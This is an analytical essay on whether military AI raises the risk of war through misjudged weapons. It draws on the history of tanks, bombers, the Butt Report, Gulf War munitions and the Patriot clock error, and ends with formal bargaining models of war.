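# Military AI and the history of untested weapons: does the comparison hold?

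## How a misjudged weapon can lead to war, and what sets military AI apart

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work armed forces used to leave to people, such as recognising targets, steering vehicles, sorting intelligence and advising commanders. Many armed forces are now fielding it, but nobody has seen how it performs in a war between major powers. States were in the same position with tanks, bombers and precision munitions, and some misjudged those weapons. It is unclear whether AI makes such mistakes more or less likely than the earlier weapons did.

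Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, argues in *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that wars often begin when an aggressor develops a theory of quick and fairly easy victory. Such a theory, he says, often rests partly on new technology that the aggressor thinks it acquired first. He thinks AI is especially likely to encourage this kind of thinking. Because it can speed up both fighting and attacks on command-and-control systems (the links through which leaders direct their forces), a government might see it as a way to disable the enemy's leadership in a single attack. He warns leaders in the United States and China that a partial lead in AI will not make a war easy, whichever side believes it has one.

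O'Hanlon cites seven episodes, only three of which are about weapons. The air-power theorists Giulio Douhet and Billy Mitchell thought bombing would quickly terrorise a population into submission, but it failed to do so in Britain, Germany or Japan. In Vietnam, the United States trusted in helicopters and strategic bombardment. In 2003, the Bush administration hoped precision strikes would make Iraq a "cakewalk". The other four episodes are about plans, overconfidence or earlier successes. Germany's Schlieffen Plan of 1914, for beating France first and Russia second, relied on good railways and full arsenals, but the error lay in the plan. Success in France emboldened Hitler to attack the Soviet Union in 1941, and Putin may have expected Ukraine in 2022 to go like Crimea in 2014. For Korea, O'Hanlon mentions no technology, only overconfidence on one side and then on the other.

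Even the three weapons cases need careful reading. Douhet and Mitchell were wrong about how a war would go, but they did not start one. In Iraq, as O'Hanlon grants, the overthrow of Saddam Hussein was fast, but the administration overestimated how much this would settle. His list therefore supports a general warning against overconfidence better than it supports the narrower claim that new weapons lead to war, which is the claim that bears on AI in particular.

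### From a false belief to a war

Suppose two states quarrel over a strip of territory. Fighting is expensive, so if they agreed on who would probably win, both would do better to settle at once on roughly the terms that war would have produced. The settlements that both prefer to war make up their bargaining range. Now suppose one state buys a fleet of drones, and its generals put their chances of winning at seven in ten. If the rival believes this too, it will concede something, perhaps more than it had to, and the two can avoid war even if the drones are mediocre. But if the rival thinks the drones are junk and puts its own chances at six in ten, the two estimates cannot both be right. This mutual optimism may leave no terms that both governments would accept.

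In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect AI to cause this kind of misjudgment. They argue that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Different governments will therefore reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and two of them might go to war, each believing that its chances are good. The paper is mainly concerned with a future AI far more capable than anything armies have today, but current military AI is also hard to count.

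Fear, like optimism, can lead to war. Leaders who overrate a weapon that their rival is about to acquire may attack first, in a preventive war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about a technology, whatever its objective state. A state that fears a disarming first strike aided by AI may attack to forestall it, even if such a strike is technically impossible. False beliefs can also prevent war. Stephen Van Evera, in his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, lists false optimism and false pessimism among the causes of war, but he also points out that a state may be insecure without knowing it, and so refrain from a war that it might otherwise have started.

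Leaders may put too much faith in an untried weapon when they see no other good way out of a crisis. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, describes a wargame from her research in which players stood on the brink of nuclear conflict with no good options. They received a new cyber weapon for use against the enemy's nuclear command and control, and were told that the scope and duration of its effects were unclear. Players disregarded this uncertainty and overrated the weapon, which made first strikes on nuclear arsenals more likely. The tendency was strongest among those who knew least about nuclear strategy. This was a game, and the weapon was not AI, but the result fits an earlier suggestion by the political scientist Robert Jervis. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) suggested that pessimism about diplomacy and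 the long-run military balance might lead statesmen to exaggerate their chances of winning now, because a winnable war would at least be a way out.

Jervis also gives the main reason for caution in reading history this way, which is that a state can go to war and lose without having misjudged anything. In 1904 the Japanese army gave itself an even chance against Russia, and the navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan attacked anyway because its position was getting worse, and it won. A lost war therefore doesn't prove that leaders misjudged a weapon. Showing that requires evidence of what they believed beforehand.

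All of this concerns *miscalculation*, a decision to threaten, fight or escalate that rests on a false belief about what one's own or the rival's forces can do. In *inadvertent escalation*, by contrast, a conflict grows through acts that no leader intended as escalation. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, gives an example from NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army. Planners sent Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia because the missiles suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before and took them for a major escalation. NATO understood the weapon but failed to anticipate how the other side would interpret its use.

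Better weapons testing helps prevent miscalculation, but it would not have helped NATO in 1995. Better intelligence might not have helped either, since, as RAND observes, leaders often have no settled view of an act until it happens. With AI, miscalculation and unintended escalation can also occur together. A government miscalculates if it sends an autonomous patrol boat into a crisis wrongly believing that the boat will not fire. If the boat then fires, the conflict escalates even though no leader intended it.

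### What military AI covers

The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer or the internal combustion engine, not a discrete one like missiles or aircraft (CNAS, 2021). On that view, AI as a whole is comparable to the engine, and the tank is comparable to only one application of AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) lists military uses that range from predictive maintenance and disaster relief to nuclear command and control. A bad forecast of spare parts is unlikely to start a war, but three other kinds of system matter more to that risk.

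An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The closest example named in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) is Poseidon, a Russian uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear payload that could in theory lie off an enemy coast for years. Analysts dispute whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment, and it would not meet the definition if it merely carries a warhead to a target that its crew ashore has chosen. The example is still useful because a rival has to form some estimate of Poseidon despite these uncertainties.

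A *decision-support system* advises people on targets, plans or courses of action. According to Schneider, the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, monitors satellites, tasks drones and supports commanders' decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that the United States has also used such systems to speed up targeting in its war against Iran.

General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, have also been adapted for national security work. Scale AI built one such model, Defense Llama, from Meta's Llama 3. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, quote the company's pitch, which lists planning military operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities among the model's uses, but a sales pitch isn't evidence of how well the model plans.

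Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways such systems could bring a state into a war. A machine could act on its own, as when autonomous vehicles from two navies react to each other, or it could advise the people who decide. The second way has no real counterpart among earlier weapons. A general staff in the 1930s could misjudge the tank, but tanks played no part in producing the estimate. A government that uses AI to assess the balance of forces may misjudge both the weapon and the balance, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against better evidence or judgment, makes the second error harder to catch. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) warn more specifically in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that an opaque recommendation can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

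### Five features that could break the comparison

Software updates change what an AI system can do. A drone can receive a new target-recognition model overnight and look the same, whereas a tank on parade in May was the same tank in June. Sarah Kreps, writing about more advanced AI, says that outsiders can see and count nuclear missiles, while the owner of a piece of code can copy it, conceal it or disclose only part of it.

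The second feature is own-side opacity, which means that the state fielding a system cannot reliably predict how it will perform. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a "predictability problem", in which even a system that works as designed behaves in ways that people struggle to anticipate. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, finds that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. This is true of any weapon to some degree, since, as Jervis remarks, only war reveals the true military balance. But the usual account of war assumes that each state has private information about its own strength that its rival lacks, and with AI, states may have less of this information.

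Testing relies heavily on simulation because the events that matter most are rare or have never happened. Horowitz points out that an algorithm for spotting nuclear missile launches would have to learn from simulated data, because there is no large dataset of real nuclear attacks. Performance may then drop in the physical world (the simulation-to-reality gap) or because conditions in use differ from those in training and testing (distribution shift). Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* identifies a particular risk on first deployment.

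AI may also spread fast, which would shorten the diffusion lag, the time between one state first using a capability and a rival matching it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that leading AI companies cannot yet stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work. He therefore expects other states to be not far behind the United States, with computing power as their main constraint. A short lag leaves less of an advantage to fight for, though it could tempt the leader to use the advantage while it lasts.

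The last possibility is machine-speed escalation, a chain of automated actions and reactions that moves too fast for humans to review. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, drew an analogy to stock markets on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Markets already have "flash crashes", where people cannot intervene within milliseconds, and he asked whether there could be a "flash war". Speed can also help. Horowitz notes that detecting a missile launch faster might give leaders more time to think.

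### Four questions for the evidence

Since most of these features could push either way, listing them settles little. Four questions make the evidence comparable across weapons.

A misjudged weapon is more likely to lead to war when its effect on the war differs greatly from what leaders expect. A small error seldom matters, because fighting hurts both sides, which leaves some room for a settlement. Horowitz expects people to overrate a technology early on, when there is hype. Later there may be a "trust gap", when the technology has improved but its reputation has not caught up. He acknowledges that evidence on AI in nuclear systems is too thin to test this idea. Distrust could also come early. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) reports that decision-makers worry leaders will not adopt routinely unreliable AI. An army that distrusts its own system is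 unlikely to go to war relying on it, but underrating the enemy's system could still lead to war.

The risk of war depends partly on whether the rivals' forecasts of the war err in the same direction or in opposite ones. Two states that each overrate their own drones are making the same kind of mistake, but their forecasts err in opposite directions because each expects to win. If both overrate the same side's drones, they agree about who is stronger, and the side that looks weaker is likely to give way. Hype that reaches both capitals could therefore be fairly harmless or very dangerous, depending on whose AI it is about.

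Trials, exercises and other countries' wars can all correct a misjudgment about a weapon before a war begins. Updates complicate this, because they may remove a fault or a strength within months of its being observed. Kreps holds that the danger lies in a long period in which nobody can tell what anyone else has, and would prefer fast progress that rivals can observe. Brundage, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks fast competition makes developers cut corners on safety. If he is right, speed produces new errors while it exposes old ones.

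*How much time do leaders have before an act cannot be undone?* A government weighing a preventive war may have months. A commander facing a report of incoming missiles has minutes, and two automated systems that fire on each other may leave no time at all. This time has to be compared with the time it takes to correct a mistake, because a false belief does its harm when leaders must act before the evidence arrives. For example, a flaw that engineers would find within a week could be fatal to a government that has to decide tonight, though it is no danger to one that can wait a month.

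## Historical cases: what was known about tanks, bombers and precision munitions

Between the world wars, an attaché could count a rival's tanks at a parade, and an air staff could estimate its bomber numbers fairly well. Neither could observe how these weapons would perform in a large war or how commanders would use them. Precision weapons posed the same problem in 1991, and by then performance also depended on software.

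### Tanks: the exercises of 1927 and the lessons of Spain

In 1927 the British army set out to test what a fully motorised force could do. According to Hansard (1927), the British parliamentary record, the war secretary put the force under Colonel Collins at Tidworth, near Salisbury Plain, from 1 May. The Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported in *Experiments* (1927) that the force had a tank battalion, armoured cars, artillery, engineers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns. Another press report, *War of the Future*, counted 45 tanks that August, with four more in a radio-telephone section.

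The Royal Armoured Corps' *The Creation of the RAC* says the mechanised force quickly outmanoeuvred the opposing side in the large exercises on Salisbury Plain. But the force had trouble with communications, and its influential opponents used this against it, according to *Playing Catch Up* (2022), a post on the history blog Tank Archives. In March 1928 the war secretary told the Commons that the War Office did not expect mechanised forces to replace the shock tactics of the cavalry, according to a press report headed *New Warfare*. That November he announced that the units would disperse. According to Hansard (1928), he said that the force had "fulfilled its purpose" and that two new groups would extend the experiment.

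A peacetime exercise of this kind can show how fast a column moves, how often its engines fail and whether its commander can reach his tanks by radio, but it cannot show what anti-tank guns will do to the column or whether an enemy headquarters will collapse when tanks appear behind it. Believers and sceptics could therefore watch the same manoeuvres without changing their minds.

The German army gained most from the British tank experiments, although the peace treaty of 1919 forbade it to have tanks. Its soldiers used dummies in manoeuvres and tested prototypes at a secret site in the Soviet Union. But they drew their most important lessons from foreign books and articles, the historian Markus Pöhlmann writes in *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, and by 1928 they were working these into German doctrine. Mass production of German tanks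 began only in 1934. Other armies had tried tank brigades and decided against anything larger, but in October 1935 Germany formed three armoured divisions, each with nearly 12,000 men and its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers.

The Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 should have settled some of the argument about tanks, since Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all sent them. *A Little World War* (Rehman, 2026), a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, describes how differently the three armies learned from the war. The Germans found that their small Panzer I, armed only with machine guns, was no match for the Soviet T-26 and its 45 mm cannon. They sped up work on heavier tanks and became more convinced that tanks must fight together with infantry and artillery. Italy's fast motorised columns failed in the mud at Guadalajara in 1937. Italian officers reported what had gone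 wrong, but the army had no staff capable of studying the reports properly, and its forces had the same faults in 1940 and 1941.

Soviet observers correctly saw that tanks scattered among the infantry took heavy losses and achieved little. Then, in June 1937, Stalin had Marshal Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of large independent tank formations, executed, and his ideas became dangerous to defend. In 1939 the Red Army broke up its large mechanised formations and distributed the tanks among infantry divisions. It did keep the technical lesson that the T-26 needed thicker armour and a better gun, which helped shape the T-34.

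British observers disagreed about what the Spanish Civil War showed about tanks. Alaric Searle compares several of them in *Ideology and Total War*. J. F. C. Fuller, the best-known British advocate of tank warfare, went to Spain three times and concluded that the terrain, the types of tank and the quality of the troops ruled out any clear lesson for a European war. Tom Wintringham, a Communist who had fought there, rejected terrain as an excuse and thought the tank had failed. Basil Liddell Hart, military correspondent of *The Times*, never visited but held that Spain had begun to prove the defence stronger than the attack, which suited his existing view that Britain should keep its army out of a continental war.

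Rehman says that Britain, France and the United States had the information to learn more from the Spanish Civil War, and blames rigid institutions and selective reading for their failure to do so. Searle's archival evidence makes this look too harsh, at least for Britain. In January 1937 the War Office called its own figures for the two Spanish armies largely guesswork. A year later embassy officials were still relying on journalists, and the attachés made short, supervised visits to the front. Better access might not have helped much. The German army's own report of March 1939 (translated into English from a Russian translation in Tank Archives, *German Experience in the Spanish Civil War*, 2014) notes that tanks had fought in groups of fewer than 50, without proper artillery support or trained infantry. Observers could not learn from such fighting how several hundred tanks would perform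 together.

German tanks helped to overrun Poland in September 1939, but the campaign did not settle how useful they would be against other armies. Wintringham argued afterwards that they would be far less useful against a better-equipped enemy, and in October he predicted that determined infantry could stop a breakthrough in the west. In May 1940 German armoured divisions broke through at Sedan and drove to the coast, cutting off British and French forces. Pöhlmann writes that Germany had neither more tanks than its enemies nor better ones, but that it used them in a role nobody had yet tested.

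Those who trusted the defence therefore underestimated the tank, and their error persisted for more than four years after Germany founded its armoured divisions. It is much harder to show that this error caused a war. Britain and France had promised to defend Poland, and a more accurate view of the tank might have frightened them more in 1939 without releasing them from that promise.

### Bombers: the forecasts and the crisis of 1938

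By contrast, British planners overestimated the damage bombers would do. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, expected a German air offensive to last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. German bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the nearly six years of the Second World War, a tenth of the deaths forecast for those 60 days.

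Planners estimated casualties by multiplying the tonnage they thought Germany could drop by the casualties each ton would cause. They took the casualty rate from a small number of raids in the First World War. Both the tonnage and the casualty rate turned out to be too high. A government can roughly count a rival's aircraft, but it cannot bomb one of its own cities to find out how many people would die or whether the survivors would panic.

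The war in Spain also provided evidence about bombing, and some people read it correctly. By 1938, according to Searle, Liddell Hart had concluded that air attack had not produced the dramatic results many had expected, and that a combination of defences could greatly reduce its effect. In April of that year, however, the *Army Quarterly* warned of panic among the population, citing the latest raids in Spain. In July General Sir Hugh Elles, who chaired a committee on bombing and anti-aircraft experiments, complained that a gap in British intelligence left him without the technical data from Spain that he needed for his work on anti-aircraft guns.

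Two months later Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told his cabinet on 24 September that he had flown home up the Thames and imagined a German bomber on the same course. He asked what protection the government could offer the thousands of homes below. That month General Hellmuth Felmy, whose air command would have carried out any offensive against Britain, told his superiors that he lacked the means for a decisive one. Chamberlain did not know this, and at Munich he and the French premier agreed to let Germany have the territory.

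Britain had other reasons for caution besides fear of the bomber. Its army was small, the Dominions did not want to fight over Czechoslovakia, and many people in Britain thought the German claim had some merit. But the fear, which rested on a large overestimate of an untried weapon, made war less likely that autumn, to the detriment of Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the conference. Historians still argue about whether Britain or Germany made better use of the year that followed.

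### The Butt Report: an air force that did not know its own accuracy

The British also overrated their own bombers, a force they could inspect whenever they liked. In the summer of 1941, when the Royal Air Force (RAF) was bombing Germany by night, it told the cabinet that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets, according to War History Online's *The Butt Report*. The Air Ministry also published a chapter called "The Damage in Germany" in *Bomber Command* (1941). Most of the evidence for such claims came from the crews, who navigated for hours in the dark and then reported where they believed they had been.

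Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to check crews' reports against photographs taken on their raids. Butt examined 650 photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941, according to Combined Bomber Offensive (2015), a history blog. He counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. This was a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers nearly 80 square miles.

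Butt had his results by 18 August. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany as a whole, and one in ten over the Ruhr, the industrial district that mattered most. It was two in five with a full moon and one in fifteen with a new moon. Many crews never claimed to have attacked, so only about one in five of all the bombers that set out got within five miles.

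Churchill wrote to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, that it was "an awful thought" that perhaps three-quarters of the bombs went astray. Portal objected that the weather had been very poor and that Butt had covered only a tenth of the sorties. A tenth was a large enough sample if it was typical. The point about weather was fairer, but a force that meant to bomb Germany all year round had to take German weather into account.

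Senior commanders also ordered their own study. According to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, the Directorate of Bombing Operations delivered it on 22 September. Working from the damage German bombs had done to British cities, the directorate calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. But the damage to Coventry depended on German crews finding the city, so it was weak evidence of whether British crews could find Essen.

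The RAF had been bombing Germany by night since May 1940, so the false belief lasted through about fifteen months of daily use. Fixing the problem took longer than discovering it. In April 1942, according to the official history published by the Government of Canada, one Canadian pilot would claim only that his bombs had dropped "over Germany". Gee, a new radio navigation aid, could narrow a crew's position only to a diamond three to four miles long and up to half a mile wide.

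### Precision munitions: the claims of 1991 and the evaluation of 1997

Fifty years later the United States went to war against Iraq with laser-guided bombs and self-navigating missiles. The forecasts that mattered before the war were Iraq's. Saddam Hussein told an American interviewer in August 1990 that air forces had never decided a war, and he kept his army in Kuwait. The following year, coalition aircraft damaged that army so badly that the ground campaign lasted only four days. Saddam had underestimated air power, and this was clear within weeks of the start of the war.

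The American error grew after the victory. Television viewers had watched laser-guided bombs fall down air vents, footage that The Independent later called highly misleading in light of a review by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO published a summary in July 1996 and a fuller, declassified evaluation, *Operation Desert Storm*, in June 1997. It compared the claims of the Pentagon and the manufacturers with the best information collected during the war, which commanders had used to run the air campaign.

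GAO called many of the claims overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify, especially those about the F-117 stealth aircraft, the Tomahawk cruise missile and laser-guided bombs. Several major kinds of target suffered less damage than the Pentagon had told Congress. GAO interviewed more than 100 pilots. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Problems Cited With Air Weapons Used in Gulf War*, it concluded that bombing from medium and high altitude, which kept aircraft safer, had made even precision weapons less accurate.

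Pilots also reported that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity interfered with infrared and laser systems, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*. Sometimes they could not tell a tank from a truck, or whether it had already been destroyed. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, GAO warned that advanced weapons needed particular conditions, which nobody could count on in future wars. An enemy can also disrupt those conditions deliberately, as Russia later did by jamming guided munitions in Ukraine.

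The air force's supporters were furious. *GAO Launches a Dud*, published in the Air Force Association's journal, Air & Space Forces Magazine, said the 1996 summary had created the impression that stealthy aircraft and precision weapons performed no better than older, cheaper ones. The two sides were partly arguing about different things. GAO accepted that air power had achieved many of its objectives, but said the data did not support the claims for guided munitions "without qualification". That was a judgement about the evidence, and the weapons could still have been very good.

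A test range can measure how close a bomb falls to a marked target in good weather. GAO considered the war, in which all four services used large numbers of systems together, a valuable addition to such tests. Yet five years later, American institutions still could not agree on how well American weapons had worked, even though the pilots were available for interview and no enemy was concealing anything.

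### Dhahran, 25 February 1991: a fault in the clock

On the evening of 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97. No Patriot air-defence system fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Investigators could trace the exact cause of the failure, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains.

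When a Patriot radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time to predict where it will be next. The system then searches only that small region, called the range gate, and continues tracking the object only if it appears there.

The Patriot's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To use it, the software had to turn this count into seconds, which means multiplying by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The stored value was slightly too small, and the clock lost about 0.000000095 of a second with every tick. After 100 hours it had ticked 3,600,000 times:

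3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A third of a second sounds harmless, but a Scud covers a great deal of sky in that time. GAO's figures for the resulting shift imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second:

0.343 seconds × 2,000 metres per second ≈ 687 metres

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
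| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The Army had most of this information two weeks in advance. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data that showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, officials could have calculated the 20-hour limit from this data, but they did not. They thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other crews switched their systems off more often.

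They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, but did not specify how long. The Army needed time to arrange wartime transport, and the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have fixed the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, but nobody had told them how often to do it.

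The Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe, and they assumed it would move often and operate for only a few hours at each site. Under those conditions, the clock's rounding error would have been trivial. In Saudi Arabia, the Patriot stood in one place for days and faced missiles that flew more than twice as fast as the targets it was designed for.

### What had happened before, and what had not

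Militaries clearly had trouble understanding their own weapons before AI. In 1941 the RAF could not say how well its bombers were performing, and in 1991 officials could not have told a Patriot crew how long its battery could run before becoming unreliable. But both problems could be solved by inspection. Butt assessed the bombers' performance in a few weeks using photographs. GAO's investigators read the Patriot's machine instructions, checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations, and produced a table that gives the error for any running time.

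A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values, and engineers who find a failure usually cannot identify which value caused it or predict where the next failure will occur. They can still measure results, as Butt did. His figures for July were a good guide to August because the aircraft, the crews and the darkness had hardly changed. Similar figures for an AI system may no longer be accurate once the system is updated or the enemy adopts a new disguise.

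Butt also had the advantage of checking the crews' claims against independent photographs. If an armed force uses AI to choose targets and related software to assess the damage, both may make the same mistakes, and an analyst who relies on them could find that they agree completely even when both are wrong.

Software changes also altered a weapon's performance in 1991. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each installation shut a battery down for at least an hour or two. An observer counting launchers at Dhahran would have seen no difference between 25 February, when the system could not track incoming missiles, and 26 February, when it had the corrected software. Those six modifications adapted one system to one kind of target, whereas retraining an AI model can alter many of its responses at once, including some that nobody meant to change.

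Testing weapons under conditions unlike those of war also predates military AI. German soldiers rehearsed with dummy tanks, and GAO investigators intercepted Scuds in a simulation in Alabama. A simulated interception that starts with a newly reset clock would never reveal a fault that takes 20 hours to develop. This problem is close to what engineers now call distribution shift, but a programmer in 1991 could at least have reasoned about it from the code.

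The tank is only a partial precedent for the rapid spread of military AI. Ideas about armoured warfare spread through books, but Germany still had to build factories, train crews and manufacture thousands of vehicles. A state that steals a trained model gets working software along with the idea, although it still needs weapons to put it in.

None of these cases is a precedent for machine-speed escalation. The Patriot could operate automatically, and in 2003 Patriots shot down friendly aircraft, but a Scud in flight did not react to anything the Patriot did.

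### The wars that did not happen

Cases like these are also a biased sample. Historians write about misjudged weapons mainly when a war has followed, and the list of overconfident governments compiled by O'Hanlon of Brookings comes almost entirely from wars that went badly. Such a list cannot show how dangerous the misjudgments were without a comparison to crises that ended peacefully. If leaders had misjudged a new weapon before eight wars out of ten, but also in 80 out of 100 crises that ended peacefully, the error would not distinguish the crises that turned into wars from those that did not. Nobody has counted how often leaders misjudged tanks or bombers in crises that ended peacefully, and it would be very hard to do.

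In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had pulled far ahead in bombers, and then in missiles. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, recalls that both gaps were mythical and that neither belief led to a war between the two powers, but argues that the beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both beliefs were mistakes about numbers. The weapons could in principle be counted, but that did not help much when they stood on airfields and launch sites deep inside a closed country.

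Such errors are also harder to recognise when no war follows. A government that overrates a weapon and backs down may never find out that it was wrong, and historians may not either. The forecast of 600,000 deaths became a famous mistake because Germany did eventually bomb Britain and officials counted the dead. Had there been no war after 1938, the forecast might still seem sensible, and Chamberlain's caution might still seem a response to a danger that everyone agreed was real.

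## Formal models: when uncertainty about weapons leads to war

Britain overestimated the German bomber force in 1938 and gave way, while Russia underestimated the Japanese army in 1904, refused to give way and ended up at war. Both governments were badly wrong about a force that had yet to fight a great power, so the size of the error does not explain why only one of these crises ended in a settlement. Political scientists use bargaining models to work out when two governments could strike a deal. These models leave out most of what happens in a real cabinet meeting, but using one requires specifying who is wrong about what, and that detail is often missing from warnings about AI and miscalculation.

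### The arithmetic of a settlement

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the model that most later work starts from. He wanted to know why governments that understand the losses war brings don't agree beforehand on the terms that fighting would produce.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, measured against the value of the territory. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If they instead agree to give A a share x, both do better than by fighting as long as

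p − cA < x < p + cB

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Its width is cA + cB, the sum of the two sides' costs of war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. If A has an even chance of winning and each side's costs are 0.1, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory. The result assumes that the two sides can divide the territory and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks neither assumption is demanding. If the territory is hard to divide evenly, governments can usually make up the difference with money or concessions on another issue.

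Now let the governments disagree. A puts its own chance at pA, and B puts A's chance at pB. A will accept no less than pA − cA and B will concede no more than pB + cB, so no deal exists when

pA − pB > cA + cB

If war costs each side 0.1, bargaining fails only when A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than 0.2. If A's estimate is 0.65 and B's is 0.40, A insists on at least 0.55 but B will concede at most 0.50, so no agreement is possible. The true probability is not part of this condition, so both sides can be wrong and still settle. If both believe 0.65 when the truth is 0.50, the range of acceptable deals runs from 0.55 to 0.75, as wide as if both were right, and they settle peacefully on terms that favor A too much. If only B makes this mistake and A knows the truth, the range widens to 0.40 to 0.75. Britain's error in 1938 was of this kind.

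The table shows the share of disputes in which honest mistakes would rule out any settlement acceptable to both sides. It assumes that each side's costs are 0.1 and that errors in the estimates are random and follow a bell curve. A standard deviation of 0.10 means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within ten percentage points of the truth.

| Standard deviation of each estimate | Independent errors | Partly shared errors (correlation 0.75) | Independent errors, and each side also overrates itself by 0.05 |
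|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2% | almost 0% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.2% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 24% | 8% | 36% |

Doubling the standard deviation of each side's error from 0.05 to 0.10 makes deadlock more than thirty times as common. This is the strongest argument for worrying about any untried weapon, including AI, but it depends on the errors being independent or leaning in each side's own favour. Two governments that read the same test scores and believe the same sales talk about a system will share much of their error, which at a standard deviation of 0.20 reduces the frequency of deadlock from 24% to 8%. If each side instead overrates its own drones enough to add five percentage points to its estimated chance of winning, deadlock is as common at a standard deviation of 0.10 as it would be at 0.20 without the bias.

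Halving both sides' losses from fighting has the same effect as doubling their forecasting errors, because only the ratio of the two matters. If leaders expect to lose less in a war because uncrewed weapons put machines at risk in place of soldiers, the bargaining range shrinks even when everyone forecasts as well as before.

Nobody knows the right standard deviation for a war between the United States and China, so these percentages aren't forecasts. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, goes further by treating his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining any particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

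### Learning from the other side's confidence

The table assumes that each government keeps its estimate whatever the other does. That would be strange, because a rival that looks weak but mobilises and refuses to back down may have information that the other government lacks.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object to the idea that mutual optimism causes wars. They use the example of a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both then agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice has rolled a 4. She is more likely to beat a random roll than lose to it, so she is tempted to play. But Bob reasons the same way and will agree only if he has at least a 4, so the best she can hope for is a tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, which makes a 5 a bad bet and leaves only the 6.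 Two sixes tie, and both players would still pay the fee, so neither ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay argue that rational governments would treat an opponent's willingness to fight as bad news about their own chances and would settle. They assume that war happens only if both sides stand firm, and that either side can choose a settlement at any moment before the fighting starts. They don't claim that all crises meet these conditions, but use them to create a setting in which only mutual optimism could cause a war. They find that it can't, even when the players make certain mistakes in handling information.

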